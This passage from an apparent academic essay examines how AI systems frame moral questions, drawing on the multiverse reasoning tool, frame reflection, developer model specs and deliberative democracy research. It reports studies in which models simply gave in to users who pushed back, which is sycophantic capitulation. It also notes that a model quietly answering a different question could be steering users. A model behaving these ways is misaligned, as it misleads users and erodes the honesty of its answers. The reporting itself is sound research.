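| Second reply moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
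| Revisions made on principle | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Mean Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The mean score for Claude is hard to reconcile with Vishwarupe and colleagues' finding that only 11.6 percent of its second replies scoped at all. A reply that doesn't scope gets 0 and no reply can get more than 1, so the mean shouldn't exceed 0.116 unless it leaves out many of the conversations. The component figures are safer to use, though they may be slightly harsh on the models because coders had to treat doubtful revisions as giving in. The researchers call the study illustrative, and newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

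Their score also doesn't measure framing. A model could earn full marks by replying that, from another perspective, mandatory voting is no more coercive than jury duty, and holding to that with reasons, while coercion remains the only issue. The results still matter for any design that runs over several turns, because a model that drops an opposing view as soon as the user complains may well drop an unfamiliar framing too.

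### Separating structure from framing

Another experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two. They asked GPT-4o to act as an advertising copywriter and pitch a solar panel product that would appeal to conservatives. In their pilots, prompts like this had produced ideological details, such as a company founded by a veteran. They also asked ten simulated conservatives which features they would personally want, and had a moderator turn the answers into a pitch. Few of those answers were ideological. Twenty real conservatives each compared 15 pairs of pitches, and they preferred the pitches based on the simulated conservatives' answers 88 percent of the time.

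The experiment changed the question as well as the structure, so either could explain why the framing shifted from what conservatives believe to what a household needs. A single model might have done just as well if asked what it would want from a solar company if it were a particular conservative homeowner.

A cleaner test would vary two instructions independently, one about structure and one about framing.

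| | No instruction about framing | Told to include views that reject the others' question |
|---|---|---|
| List | A | B |
| Dialogue | C | D |

The model, the moral questions, the number of views and the word limit would be the same in all four conditions. People would label the question each view answers, perhaps with help from a tool like QUDsim, and calculate the framing entropy $H(F)$ for each condition. If each letter stands for that condition's $H(F)$, C − A is the effect of dialogue alone and B − A is the effect of the framing instruction alone. (D − C) − (B − A) is how much more the instruction raises $H(F)$ in a dialogue than in a list.

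Suppose the averages were 0.3 bits for A, 1.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 1.3 for D. The instruction would add 0.9 bits in either structure, and dialogue would add only 0.1. A developer could then keep the list and change the prompt. If D were 1.8 instead, the instruction would add 1.4 bits in a dialogue, which would be good evidence that some framings need the extra room a dialogue provides. The first pattern seems more likely, because a model that writes a dialogue about whether eating meat is wrong starts from the same question as one that writes a list.

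Entropy alone would miss part of Nussbaum's point. A list might include Diamond's view and correctly label it as answering a different question, but still express it in a form that Diamond would disown. So people who hold each view should also read the original responses and rate how faithfully they express it. If Nussbaum is right, dialogues or stories should get better ratings than lists for some views, even where the entropy is the same.

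Neither Ashkinaze and colleagues nor Vishwarupe and colleagues ran this comparison. Plurals would be convenient for it because its users can change an agent's task and the structure independently.

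## Offering alternative framings of the question

A model that writes a dialogue about eating meat will probably start from the same question as one that writes a list. But a system can also show the user several ways to pose her question, before or instead of giving verdicts, and let her decide which ones to pursue.

### Frame reflection

Donald Schön and Martin Rein, public policy researchers at MIT, had a similar idea in the early 1990s. They wanted to explain why some disputes last for decades regardless of the evidence. Their examples in *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (Rein and Schön, 1991) include nuclear arms, welfare and the status of women. They argue that people in these disputes construct the problem from a combination of facts, values, theories and interests, and so disagree even "about the nature of their disagreements".

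Schön and Rein developed the idea in a 1994 book, *Frame Reflection*. Braun, in *Between representation and narration*, quotes their definition of frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation", which pick out a few features of a situation that is too complex to take in whole. Because frames are mostly tacit, Schön and Rein looked for them in the stories people tell. The same changes to a neighbourhood can be urban renewal in one story and gentrification in another, and each story has its own problem, culprits and remedy. More facts don't settle the dispute, because each side's frame determines what that side counts as a fact and sees as its interest.

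A frame in this sense contains part of the verdict. Anyone who tells the gentrification story has more or less said that somebody should stop it. When a system offers framings of a moral question, each one should leave the verdict more open than that, so that the user doesn't settle on an answer just by choosing a framing.

Schön and Rein thought that people in a dispute could notice their own frames and change them. In the book's case on homelessness in Massachusetts, the people designing the policy changed their view of what the problem was. Rein later called this "primary reframing", which *Primary and secondary reframing* describes as an open deliberation, based on argument and evidence, in which participants reappraise how they first framed the issue.

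Braun objects that resolving a conflict isn't always good, since a settlement can preserve unequal power by co-opting the people who were fighting it. This matters less for a chatbot, which can show a user several framings without getting anyone to agree. But according to course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, frames are very hard to change even after people have identified them, so a user might read three framings and keep the one she came with. *From policy frames to framing* treats framing as something people do over time, by naming things and telling stories, and ties it to their identities. A user can learn from a list of framings that some households ask what their religious law requires, but choosing that framing doesn't commit her to living by that law.

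### The conceptual multiverse

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues present a system they built that offers framings in this way. The name comes from statistics, where two analysts can test the same hypothesis on the same data and reach opposite conclusions, perhaps because one of them excluded the outliers. A multiverse analysis runs the defensible combinations of such choices and reports how the conclusion changes. Ye and colleagues wanted to do the same for conceptual choices, such as how to frame a question, what to assume and what to value.

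The running example is "Should we fear death?" A chatbot might reply that fearing death is natural but not useful. That answers the easier question of whether the fear is useful, and the user may not notice the substitution.

The multiverse represents reasoning as a series of states connected by steps. A state records everything settled so far, and a step is an instruction that turns one state into the next. One path goes like this:

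1. The starting state, $s_0$, is the user's question.
2. Step $t_1$ is to ask whether death takes something valuable from the person who dies. The new state, $s_1$, contains this clarified question and a note that sets aside how it feels to contemplate dying.
3. Step $t_2$ is to count as lost all the experience the person would otherwise have had. State $s_2$ contains this commitment as well as the earlier one.
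4. Further steps lead to $s_n$, the answer that we should fear death because it deprives us of everything we might have lived.

In symbols, the path is

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{t_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{t_2} s_2 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_n$$

At $s_0$, the reasoning could instead start from the experience of confronting mortality, including dread and avoidance. This might lead to the answer that death gives life its urgency and meaning, and that people who fear death misunderstand how it benefits them.

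A decision is the set of steps available at a given state. The user sees a question and a few options, but never the steps themselves. The question might be how to approach whether to fear death. Each option is paired with a step and states what she commits to by choosing it. The option paired with $t_1$ is that the answer depends on whether death deprives us of something valuable.

In philosophy, the first decision is always which approach to take. The user might analyse what "fear" and "death" mean, start from lived experience, or trace how anxiety about death developed over the centuries. Later decisions depend on that choice. For example, the user might then distinguish terror from sober recognition, or ask why nonexistence after death should harm us if nonexistence before birth did not.

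This structure can include replies that change the question, which were hard to fit in the Overton window. The first step can replace *x* with another question, *x′*, and the branches below it contain the answers to *x′*. The user opens only the branches she wants to see.

A philosophy multiverse contains 60 decisions and 140 answers on average. If it is a simple tree, every answer and every decision except the first follows from exactly one option, which makes 199 options, or about 3.3 per decision. If the branches were also roughly equal in length, a user would reach an answer after about four choices.

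The interface also lets her work backwards from an answer. It shows the answers still reachable from the option she has selected, and she can click one to see the decisions that led to it. This helps with framing in particular, because few people can choose between two ways of posing a question without seeing which answers each leads to.

### How the system checks its own tree

Ye and colleagues point out that anyone can prompt a good model for something that looks like a multiverse. They wanted a multiverse that could be inspected and improved, so they divided the work among three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One agent writes the multiverse as a Python program, following written guidance for the domain. Another runs six checks on it, and a third repairs whatever fails.

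| Check | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | The checking model can't find a second plausible result of a step that differs substantially from the listed one |
| Faithfulness | Each step does what its option states and nothing more |
| Distinctness | The model can match every option to its step, and every step to its option |
| Consistency | No option contradicts a choice made earlier on the path |
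| Completeness | The model can't propose a plausible option that is missing |
| Question continuity | The model can't propose a highly plausible next question that differs from the actual one |

The faithfulness check helps catch hidden framings. Suppose a decision about eating meat includes the option "It depends on how the animal is treated", but the paired step covers only how much pain the animal feels. The check should flag this step because it commits the user to more than she agreed to. She might also care whether the animal could move around or raise its young.

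The completeness check could even undo a shared framing. If the only options at the first decision were the animal's pain and its rights, the checking model might propose the household's religious law, and the repair agent would add it. The check amounts to a request for alternatives at every decision, which should help because the chatbots in Haghighi and colleagues' study offered alternatives to their first answers only when asked.

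Repairs can cause new failures. When the repair agent makes a vague step specific enough to pass the unambiguity check, the step may do more than its option describes and fail the faithfulness check.

What counts as plausible depends on the domain, so Ye and colleagues worked with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. Through repeated conversations, they turned each expert's sense of good reasoning into written principles and a worked example. The checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91 percent of held-out test cases.

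That is good agreement for a matter of judgment, but a path involves many judgments. Six checks on each of four decisions make 24 verdicts. If errors were independent and as common as in the test cases, at least one verdict would differ from the expert's about 90 percent of the time ($1 - 0.91^{24}$). Ye and colleagues treat the checks as pointing in a generally correct direction, not as certifying the result. Agreement with one professor also doesn't show that other philosophers would agree. Their philosophy expert remarked that philosophers mostly argue about which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate, and the calibration had already settled both.

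### What the students did with it

Ye and colleagues tried the system with 15 students at their university, five in each domain. The philosophy students had each taken at least one course in the subject, and they chose a question in advance. They discussed it with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then spent up to 20 minutes exploring a multiverse prepared for their question and revised the essay.

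| Question | First answer | Change after using the multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Is being happy different from thinking you are happy? | Yes | Kept the argument and added open questions, such as whether happiness depends on a person's worldview |
| Is a choice still genuine if someone could predict it perfectly? | Yes, if you believe you have several options | Kept the answer but added that a genuine choice requires deliberation |
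| Without struggle, what is left to admire in a person? | Character, with struggle as one factor among many | Concluded that struggle informs admiration, because we relate to others through it |
| Should we fear death? | Yes, because it is eternal nothingness | Kept the answer but separated several readings of the question first, and added a second reason |
| Is being identical different from being indistinguishable? | Yes | Reversed the answer to no |

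Only the essay on death clearly changed in how it treated the question. In the revised version, the student writes that some people take "should" to be about whether fearing death changes how we live, and whether that would be good, while others talk about how death gives life meaning. The student then says the essay will answer whether it is rational to fear eternal nothingness.

The essay on choice added a requirement, and the essay on identity dropped the idea that an object has an identity beyond its observable properties. Both kept their original questions. The essay on struggle replaced its question with an easier one, about what the writer admires in people apart from their struggles, but Ye and colleagues list only the new conclusion as the revision.

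The students' comments are stronger evidence that they noticed the framings. The student who wrote about death said the multiverse showed that "people are fundamentally interpreting this question differently", for instance as normative, rational or sociological. The student who wrote about choice said ChatGPT had made the issue feel like an even split between people who agreed and disagreed, whereas the multiverse had "so many different framings and approaches" leading to the same answer. That student would not have thought to ask ChatGPT for a theological framing without first seeing the multiverse.

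The student writing about death noticed another framing but didn't adopt it, and remained fully confident that we should fear death. The revised essay describes the philosophers who discuss death's meaning as answering some other question. But it now states which question it answers, which is an improvement even though the conclusion is the same.

Five students in AI alignment annotation had to say how an assistant should respond to a difficult request involving a blog post about curing cancer with cow urine. One student traced a group of bad answers to a single flawed assumption near the top of the tree and asked whether it was possible to reject everything below it at once. A flat list would have presented those answers as separate positions, without showing the assumption they shared.

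Some students found the multiverse difficult. The student who wrote about happiness called it "overwhelming", though it also gave them ideas that would make them more confident in their answer. The student who wrote about identity preferred ChatGPT for following one line of thought and worried about "losing the plot, losing the original question". That student also felt at risk of letting the structure take over the inquiry, but ultimately found the multiverse very helpful. Another student, deciding how an assistant should answer "Is homosexuality a sin?", ended up with clearer values and less confidence. A poetry student felt cluttered by so many lines and reported learning nothing.

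Of the five philosophy students, one complained of too much material and another feared losing track of the question. Both were thoughtful people who had volunteered for an hour or more of this work. Someone who asks a chatbot about meat while planning dinner will probably have less patience.

### Limits of the checks and the study

The completeness check finds only the options that the checking model can generate. The same model wrote the tree, so it may well miss a framing that it left out the first time. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives evidence that models differ in which options they can generate, using the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" There is more than one film, and one model may have learned both films and their answers while another has learned only one. The study therefore estimates which interpretations each model can reach by testing whether the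 model can go from a candidate answer to a clarified question and back to the same answer.

A developer could borrow this idea and run the completeness check with several different models. If each of three models independently had a 30 percent chance of detecting a missing framing, all three would miss it about 34 percent of the time ($0.7^3$), compared with 70 percent for one model. The gain would be smaller if the models tended to miss the same framings. People would also need to do some of the checking, because moral questions have no outside list of correct interpretations like the one film credits provide.

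The checks also work poorly for users who come to reject a question partway through. Suppose a user deciding whether to eat meat starts by asking what we owe animals, answers two questions about pain, and then begins to doubt that any of this settles what her family should eat. An option expressing her doubt would fail the consistency check because it would contradict her first choice. The continuity check may penalise a new question about her family because it would look like a change of subject. The completeness check would not find anything missing, because it ignores options that the path has already ruled out.

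Ye and colleagues added the consistency rule to keep each path moving forward. The user can still return to the first decision and choose again, if it has an option that suits her. But people often see what is wrong with a question only after trying to answer it, and by then she would have nothing to click. A simple fix would be to add an option such as "I don't think this is the right question" to every decision, exempt it from these checks and link it to the start.

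The study can't show how much the multiverse contributed, because the baseline always came first. Students then revised essays they had already drafted, with up to half an hour of extra work. Ye and colleagues answer that the students could talk to ChatGPT until they felt ready to stop, and that all five in philosophy reached a natural stopping point within the time allowed. That makes it less likely that more of the same conversation would have helped, but a simpler remedy, such as asking ChatGPT for five readings of the question, might have. One student thought that getting comparable value from ChatGPT would take about ten times the work, but nobody tested this.

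The two conditions also used different models, since ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 at the time. One student blamed ChatGPT's model for the disappointing conversation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a study this small couldn't separate the effects of the generated tree, the checks and the interface.

A better test of the framings would recruit many more people, including some who have never studied philosophy, and give half of them the multiverse first. Another group would get a plain one-page list of readings of the question, written by the same model. If that group separated the readings in their essays as often as people who used the multiverse, developers could offer framings without building a tree of 60 decisions. The test should also include questions about how participants live, such as what they eat or how they treat their parents, because none of the five philosophy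 questions required anyone to reconsider these things.

### Asking the user, or asking other people

A system could also ask the user how she understands her question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answer it without asking for clarification. The rate of clarifying questions reached only about 5 percent for ambiguous questions without context, and was even lower when context was added. Claude models were the most likely to ask.

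*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and model behaviour and found that people also usually let ambiguous language pass without asking for clarification, mostly because the speaker had left it ambiguous to be efficient. When people did ask, they tended to act first and then check whether they had done the right thing. Models designed for reasoning asked more often than other models.

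Acting first and checking afterwards would suit a chatbot. It could answer the question about meat in terms of what we owe animals, then ask whether the user had that in mind or was wondering about her own community's rules. She would get something useful immediately and learn that the answer had a framing. But both of these studies concern ambiguous wording or reference. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has no such ambiguous word, and the user may not have decided what she means until she sees the possibilities, so a clarifying question that lists them also offers her a short menu of framings.

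After ranking some ordinary responses, the student with the question about homosexuality and sin wanted the assistant to ask which religious tradition and context the user had in mind. After exploring the multiverse, the student added a second ideal response, an organised overview that starts with the broad picture and names the traditions that disagree. The overview seems right for a user who doesn't know enough to answer the clarifying question.

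Framings can also come from people other than the user. Polis is an online consultation tool in which participants vote on short statements and can write their own. OvertonBench finds its viewpoints through similar voting. If a city used Polis to consult residents about meat in school lunches, a parent could write that the real issue is who gets to decide what children eat, and everyone else could agree or disagree. The votes would show roughly how many people prefer that question, which a model can't establish by generating framings. The organisers would still write the opening prompt, and participants can't reply to one another at length.

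A citizens' assembly allows much longer discussion. Randomly chosen residents meet several times to consider a question, called the remit, and recommend what to do. The body that commissions the assembly normally writes the remit, but the rules can let members revise it. An assembly asked how to reduce meat consumption might decide, after hearing from farmers, to ask how the region could earn a living from something other than meat. This is close to what Schön and Rein meant by reframing, because the members reach the new question by working on the old one.

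Braun describes a real change of this kind, drawing on the political scientist Jutta Joachim's study of population policy at the United Nations. In 1974, governments of the global North, led by the United States, treated population growth in the South as a threat to stability. Over the next 20 years, women's organisations got the UN to treat it also as a matter of women's health and reproductive rights, and a major UN programme adopted in Cairo in 1994 featured those rights prominently. The new framing favoured different policies, such as providing contraceptives that women control themselves, like diaphragms, which health activists preferred to sterilisation and hormone implants.

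The activists also disagreed about whether to work within the population question. Radical critics thought that doing so even as a tactic would support the idea that overpopulation in the South causes poverty. A list of positions on how best to slow population growth would have left out both the question about women's health and the radicals' refusal. The people affected by the policy raised both, but it is hard to say whether a model in 1974 would have proposed either.

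These methods are far too slow to use for each user's question, but a developer could collect framings of a few hundred common moral questions in advance, from consultations, published debates and religious communities, and have the model retrieve them. The model would then have to find framings by itself only for unusual questions.

### Eating meat, posed in three ways

For "Is it wrong to eat meat?", a system might offer the following three framings.

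| Way of posing the question | What helps to answer it | Verdicts it opens |
|---|---|---|
| What do we owe the animal? | How the animal lived, how it died, and whether a painless death wrongs it | Never eat it; eat it only if it lived well; eat it freely |
| What does my community ask of me? | The community's law or custom, and how far it binds me | Give up meat; avoid certain kinds or certain days; eat it, because no rule forbids it |
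| What should we use the land for? | How much land each kind of meat takes, and what else could grow there | Give up beef first; eat only animals that graze where crops won't grow; eat what you like, but campaign for different farm policies |

The four positions on the original list all belong in the first row. Each row contains verdicts that conflict, so the user can choose a way of posing the question without settling the answer. If the nine entries are equally prominent, the framing entropy $H(F)$ is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. It was 0 for the original list, and it would still be 0 for a list of nine positions all about what we owe animals.

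The middle column matters as much as the verdicts because it shows that each question depends on different facts. A user who wants to know how calves live needs a description of farms, while one who wonders what her community asks of her may need to talk to someone in it, and the system can tell her so.

The system could leave out the last column and show only the questions, which would be shorter and avoid pushing her towards a conclusion. But she might not see why the choice of question matters without seeing what follows from it, and someone who asked whether eating meat is wrong could reasonably feel that the system had dodged. A quick reply probably needs only one sentence on each question with its main verdicts, with the rest available if she wants it.

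These three framings leave out some people's questions. Diamond's question, about how we come to see a creature as something to eat, would need another row, and its last column would be difficult to fill in. A person worried about her own character might want a row about how the habit shapes it. A blank row would let users write a question the developer had missed, and the developer could add the common ones to the table.

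The rows also shouldn't be read as votes, since their verdicts can look opposed without conflicting. But a user still has to decide what to eat if she finds "eat it freely" convincing in the first row and her community's law tells her to give up meat. The table can help by showing where the questions favour different foods. Replacing beef with chicken saves a lot of land, but it also means killing many more animals for the same amount of meat, because a chicken is much smaller than a cow. A user might therefore stop buying chicken after seeing only the first row, or start buying more of it after seeing only the third.

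## Who selects the framings, and what they do to readers

Whoever chose the three rows of that table left out the eater's character and Diamond's question about how we come to see a creature as food. The other designs require similar choices. A developer who wants answers in a tradition's own terms has to pick the traditions, and one who wants a dialogue has to decide which speaker may say that the others are asking the wrong question.

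### What makes a framing reasonable

A position can enter the Overton window because enough people agree with it, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling to find out whether they do. Polling works less well for framings, because people can use a framing without having an opinion about it. Jake weighed the druggist's property against a life, but nobody asked him whether the Heinz dilemma was about property and life. He might have said yes, and might also have agreed with Amy's version if someone had read it to him. A poll would then record that he agreed with both descriptions, but would not show which one he had used in his reasoning.

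A better criterion would be whether a living community reasons with a framing when making decisions. Researchers could check this from rulings, sermons or the minutes of meetings. A framing that asks what a household's religious law requires would pass easily.

But campaigners are a community too, and they choose framings to win. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe an example from Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Under the proposal, parliament would appoint the president. Monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in portraying the proposal as an elitist "politician's republic". Many people used that framing, and it left little doubt about how to vote. The criterion also excludes framings that no group has taken up yet. In 1974, for example, it might have excluded the framing of population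 policy as a matter of women's health.

Selecting framings by their scholarly support would admit some that few people use, such as Hursthouse's question about abortion, but it would also favour whatever academics already write about. Hursthouse's alien anthropologist found hundreds of articles on the status of the fetus, and a developer who counted articles would give that framing the most room. Amy's way of seeing the druggist would have had no support until Gilligan wrote about it. Academic vocabulary can also be loaded without sounding so. The term "moral status", for example, suggests that the answer lies in some property of the animal or the fetus.

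A third possible criterion is endorsement after reflection. Researchers would show people several framings, let them discuss each one, and ask which they would still want to have when thinking about the issue. Of the three criteria, only this one tests a framing against its rivals. Its weakness is that whoever runs the sessions decides what counts as having reflected. Dryzek and Niemeyer collect seven tests that critics of liberal pluralism have proposed for values in public debate, including that a value should not be dogmatic, deny other people's identity, or claim superior rationality. A secular panel could easily find a framing based on divine law dogmatic, although it is the one a religious household needs.

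Restricting the panel to reasonable people would make this worse if "reasonable" had a political meaning. Rawls defined a reasonable person as someone committed to basic liberal principles, so Dryzek and Niemeyer find it unsurprising that reasonable people in his sense endorse a liberal idea of justice.

These criteria fail in different cases, so a developer could admit a framing that meets any one of them and then use the verdicts to check separately for loaded framings. If everyone who uses a framing reaches the same conclusion, so that the entropy of verdicts within it is zero, the framing probably contains the conclusion. "Should we let farmers torture animals for profit?" fails this check, while "What do we owe the animal?" passes. A framing that fails should be reviewed rather than automatically excluded, because some fair questions have one answer. For example, nearly everyone who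 asks what we owe to enslaved people will conclude that we owe them freedom.

### What developers' rules allow

In practice, the companies that train the models make many of these selections. OpenAI's Model Spec directs the company's models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and use neutral rather than loaded terms. It should also be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold in words that people who hold it would recognise.

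Both sets of rules leave room for reframing. If many people think a question poses a false choice, their objection is a significant view that a fair description would include. OpenAI's phrase about reliable sources adds something like the scholarship criterion, with the same bias towards questions that experts already discuss. Anthropic's standard is closer to asking whether the dissenter would accept the list's description of her view. Diamond, for example, would presumably not recognise "It is wrong, because animals are our fellow creatures" as her case.

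A model can follow the rule about loaded terms perfectly without ever varying the framing. The rule would keep "demeaning" and "playful" out of a description of Alfred's joke. But it would allow the four original positions on meat, which contain hardly any loaded words and all rest on the assumption that the animal's features settle the question.

The Model Spec also forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. A model could be doing that if it answered a different question from the one asked without saying so. It would be less likely to break the rule if it answered the user's question directly and then added that some people would ask a different one.

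### A menu is also a framing

A table of framings presents the reader with options and leaves the choice to her. This assumes that she is in a position to choose, which some traditions deny. The objection goes like this:

1. To choose between framings, the reader has to stand outside all of them and compare.
2. On some views, the right framing isn't open to choice. A woman who keeps a religious law thinks that it binds her whether or not she would have picked it.
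3. So the table includes her question but presents it in a way that she rejects, as one option among three.
4. Adding a fourth row, which says that people shouldn't choose their framing, turns this objection into another option.

Adding another row raises the same difficulty, so the objection leads to a regress. Murdoch would object on related grounds, since she thought philosophers were wrong to make choice the centre of moral life. MacIntyre would add that the idea of a reader who stands outside every tradition itself comes from a tradition, liberalism. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that he regarded liberalism as a tradition like the others.

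The best reply is that a table can report framings without requiring readers to choose one. "Some households ask what their law requires" describes households. The woman who keeps the law can accept that description, read the other rows to learn what her neighbours are arguing about, and carry on as before. She only has to accept that other people pose the question differently, which she almost certainly knew already.

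Dryzek and Niemeyer describe people granting this in much harder circumstances. In Colorado, a mediator led 60 to 70 people through a long series of meetings on HIV and AIDS policy. The participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue until the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue and treated it as a public health issue. The Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue, because otherwise people would keep behaving in ways that put them in danger. They eventually agreed that communities contain people with a range of moral perspectives and that prevention methods need to suit that range, which both sides could sign without treating their own framing as optional.

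The reply works better for some layouts than for others. "Choose how you want to think about this" invites the reader to stand outside her tradition, while "People ask at least three questions about this" doesn't. No layout can satisfy a community that would rather its members didn't read about other framings at all.

### When people have to decide together

A committee, unlike a single reader, has reason to want a shared framing because majority voting can break down without one.

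Suppose three parents have to choose a lunch menu for a school. They have three options:

- Vegetarian: one vegetarian dish every day.
- Mixed: one dish every day, with meat in it twice a week.
- Choice: a meat dish and a vegetarian dish every day.

| Parent | What the parent takes the question to be | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | How many animals will die for these lunches? | Vegetarian, Mixed, Choice |
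| Paul | What should growing children eat? | Mixed, Choice, Vegetarian |
| Rachel | Can each family keep its own rules? | Choice, Vegetarian, Mixed |

Ines expects most children to take the meat if the school offers it every day. Paul wants children to eat some meat but not too much. Rachel puts Mixed last because her son couldn't eat the school lunch on two days a week.

The parents vote on the options in pairs. Ines and Rachel prefer Vegetarian to Mixed, Ines and Paul prefer Mixed to Choice, and Paul and Rachel prefer Choice to Vegetarian. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. If the parents vote in two rounds, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

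Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, explain that with such preferences, majority votes can't go in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

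Now suppose the parents agree that the issue is how much meat the school serves. The options then form a line from Vegetarian through Mixed to Choice. Ines's and Paul's rankings already fit this line. Rachel still prefers Choice, but she now puts Mixed second because it is nearer to Choice than Vegetarian is. Mixed then beats each of the other options by two votes to one, so the majority preferences no longer go in a circle.

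Rachel is worse off for this. The winning menu was originally her last choice, and it wins because she has stopped counting the two days a week when her son can't eat. With a different shared question, a different menu would have won.

| Shared question | Order of the options | Whose ranking changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much meat does the school serve? | Vegetarian, Mixed, Choice | Rachel's | Mixed |
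| How much room is there for families' own rules? | Mixed, Vegetarian, Choice | Paul's | Vegetarian |
| Does the menu favour meat-eating or vegetarian families? | Mixed, Choice, Vegetarian | Ines's | Choice |

In every row, one parent keeps the same favourite but swaps their second and third choices. The middle option always wins, so whoever chooses the question in this committee also decides the menu. A shared framing removes the power to fix the result through the order of the votes, but it can give much the same power to the person who proposes the framing. If the committee had asked a chatbot to summarise the issue, the chatbot might have been the one to propose it.

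Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that a shared line requires more agreement than it appears to. The voters have to agree on what its two ends mean and on the facts that decide where each option goes. They also argue that a shared line turns difference into opposition. In the second row, Paul would have to defend Mixed as the menu that leaves the least room for families' rules, although he only wanted children to eat properly. They add that once a group has adopted a line, its members can call anyone who doesn't fit it irrational. Rachel, for example, might agree that the amount of meat matters and still rank Vegetarian above Mixed for her son's sake.

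They also point out that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on how to think about it. In many countries, different kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning quite different things by it. On this view, agreeing only on the conclusion may leave more room for pluralism than sharing a framing does.

### What deliberative polls found

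List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people's preferences closer to fitting along a single line. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the original questions again.

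The measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one ordering of the options:

$$S = \frac{\text{participants who fit the best single ordering}}{\text{all participants}}$$

With three options and no ties, $S$ can't fall below 2/3, which is where the three parents started.

| Issues | Average change in $S$ |
|---|---:|
| All 13 | +0.101 |
| Seven of low salience | +0.141 |
| Three of moderate salience | +0.116 |
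| Three of high salience | −0.006 |

The biggest increase in $S$, from 0.515 to 0.803, came on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options for that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. There was little change on the three issues that had already received the most public attention.

Participants' agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues write that the more people disagreed about the options, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

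An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each group most or all of the increase occurred around the time they discussed it. The increase was also larger among people who had learned more. On the issues with enough factual questions to check, $S$ rose by 0.147 among those who knew the most at the end and by 0.052 among the rest.

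This is decent evidence that discussion can make a group's rankings fit a single line more closely, but weaker evidence that it gives people a shared framing. $S$ measures only the pattern of the rankings, and voters who copied theirs from a few politicians could produce the same pattern. List and colleagues think the results for well-informed participants count against copying as the whole explanation, which seems fair, but nobody recorded which question the participants thought they were answering. Moral disputes such as abortion are also probably more like the monarchy than electricity policy, since most people have already heard the arguments.

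In the Australian poll, the option in the middle of the best ordering won both before and after the weekend. That option was a directly elected president before the weekend and an appointed president afterwards. Dryzek and Niemeyer think the campaign may have manipulated people into the earlier ordering, which ran from elitist to non-elitist, and that the later one ran from republican to monarchist. But the new ordering can't explain the result by itself. The number of people whose first choice was an appointed president rose from 69 to 209, so many had also changed their minds about the options.

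### Agreeing on a list of framings

Dryzek and Niemeyer offer a less demanding kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. They distinguish three forms:

- In normative meta-consensus, people accept that one another's values are legitimate, though they still disagree about which should come first.
- In epistemic meta-consensus, they accept that one another's disputed beliefs are credible and relevant.
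- In preference meta-consensus, they agree on what the choice is, meaning which options are acceptable or how to arrange them.

Only the third can require a single line, and it doesn't have to. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury of 12 people that considered a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. The jurors began with five options, which could be ordered by how much access each gave to vehicles. They themselves came to think that any road would keep opening new areas to development, so the real choice was whether to close it. Seven of them ended up wanting to close it, which was not a compromise but an option at one end of the original line.

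The Colorado group had only normative meta-consensus, but it still recommended both moral education in schools, which the gay activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked. The two sides never agreed on whether AIDS was a moral or a medical issue. The mediator suggested that everyone go home when a late discussion about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice seemed likely to become a heated argument.

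This example weakens the claim that people who decide together need a common question. The group needed a common question only in the sense that it had to recommend something. On the deeper question, a list of framings that everyone recognised as legitimate was enough. But the process took months and a skilled mediator, and we can't tell from one success how often it would work.

Dryzek and Niemeyer warn against letting an observer choose the line along which people should arrange their preferences when the participants could discover it themselves. A system that helps a committee should take the same care. Before Ines, Paul and Rachel vote, it could show them that they are answering three different questions. If they then chose to settle the menu by the amount of meat, it could remind them that this leaves out Rachel's son. They might then find a fourth option, such as adding a vegetarian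 dish on the two meat days.

None of this gives a system a reason to impose a shared framing on someone who is deciding about her own dinner. Her decision doesn't involve a vote, so if she finds all three questions worth asking, she doesn't need to arrange her options in a line.

### How framings affect readers

Framings shown side by side can still influence readers unequally. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on competing frames, including one about a proposal to limit a city's growth. Some frames emphasized saving open space, and others emphasized the economic cost. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out, while a weak frame did little against a strong one.

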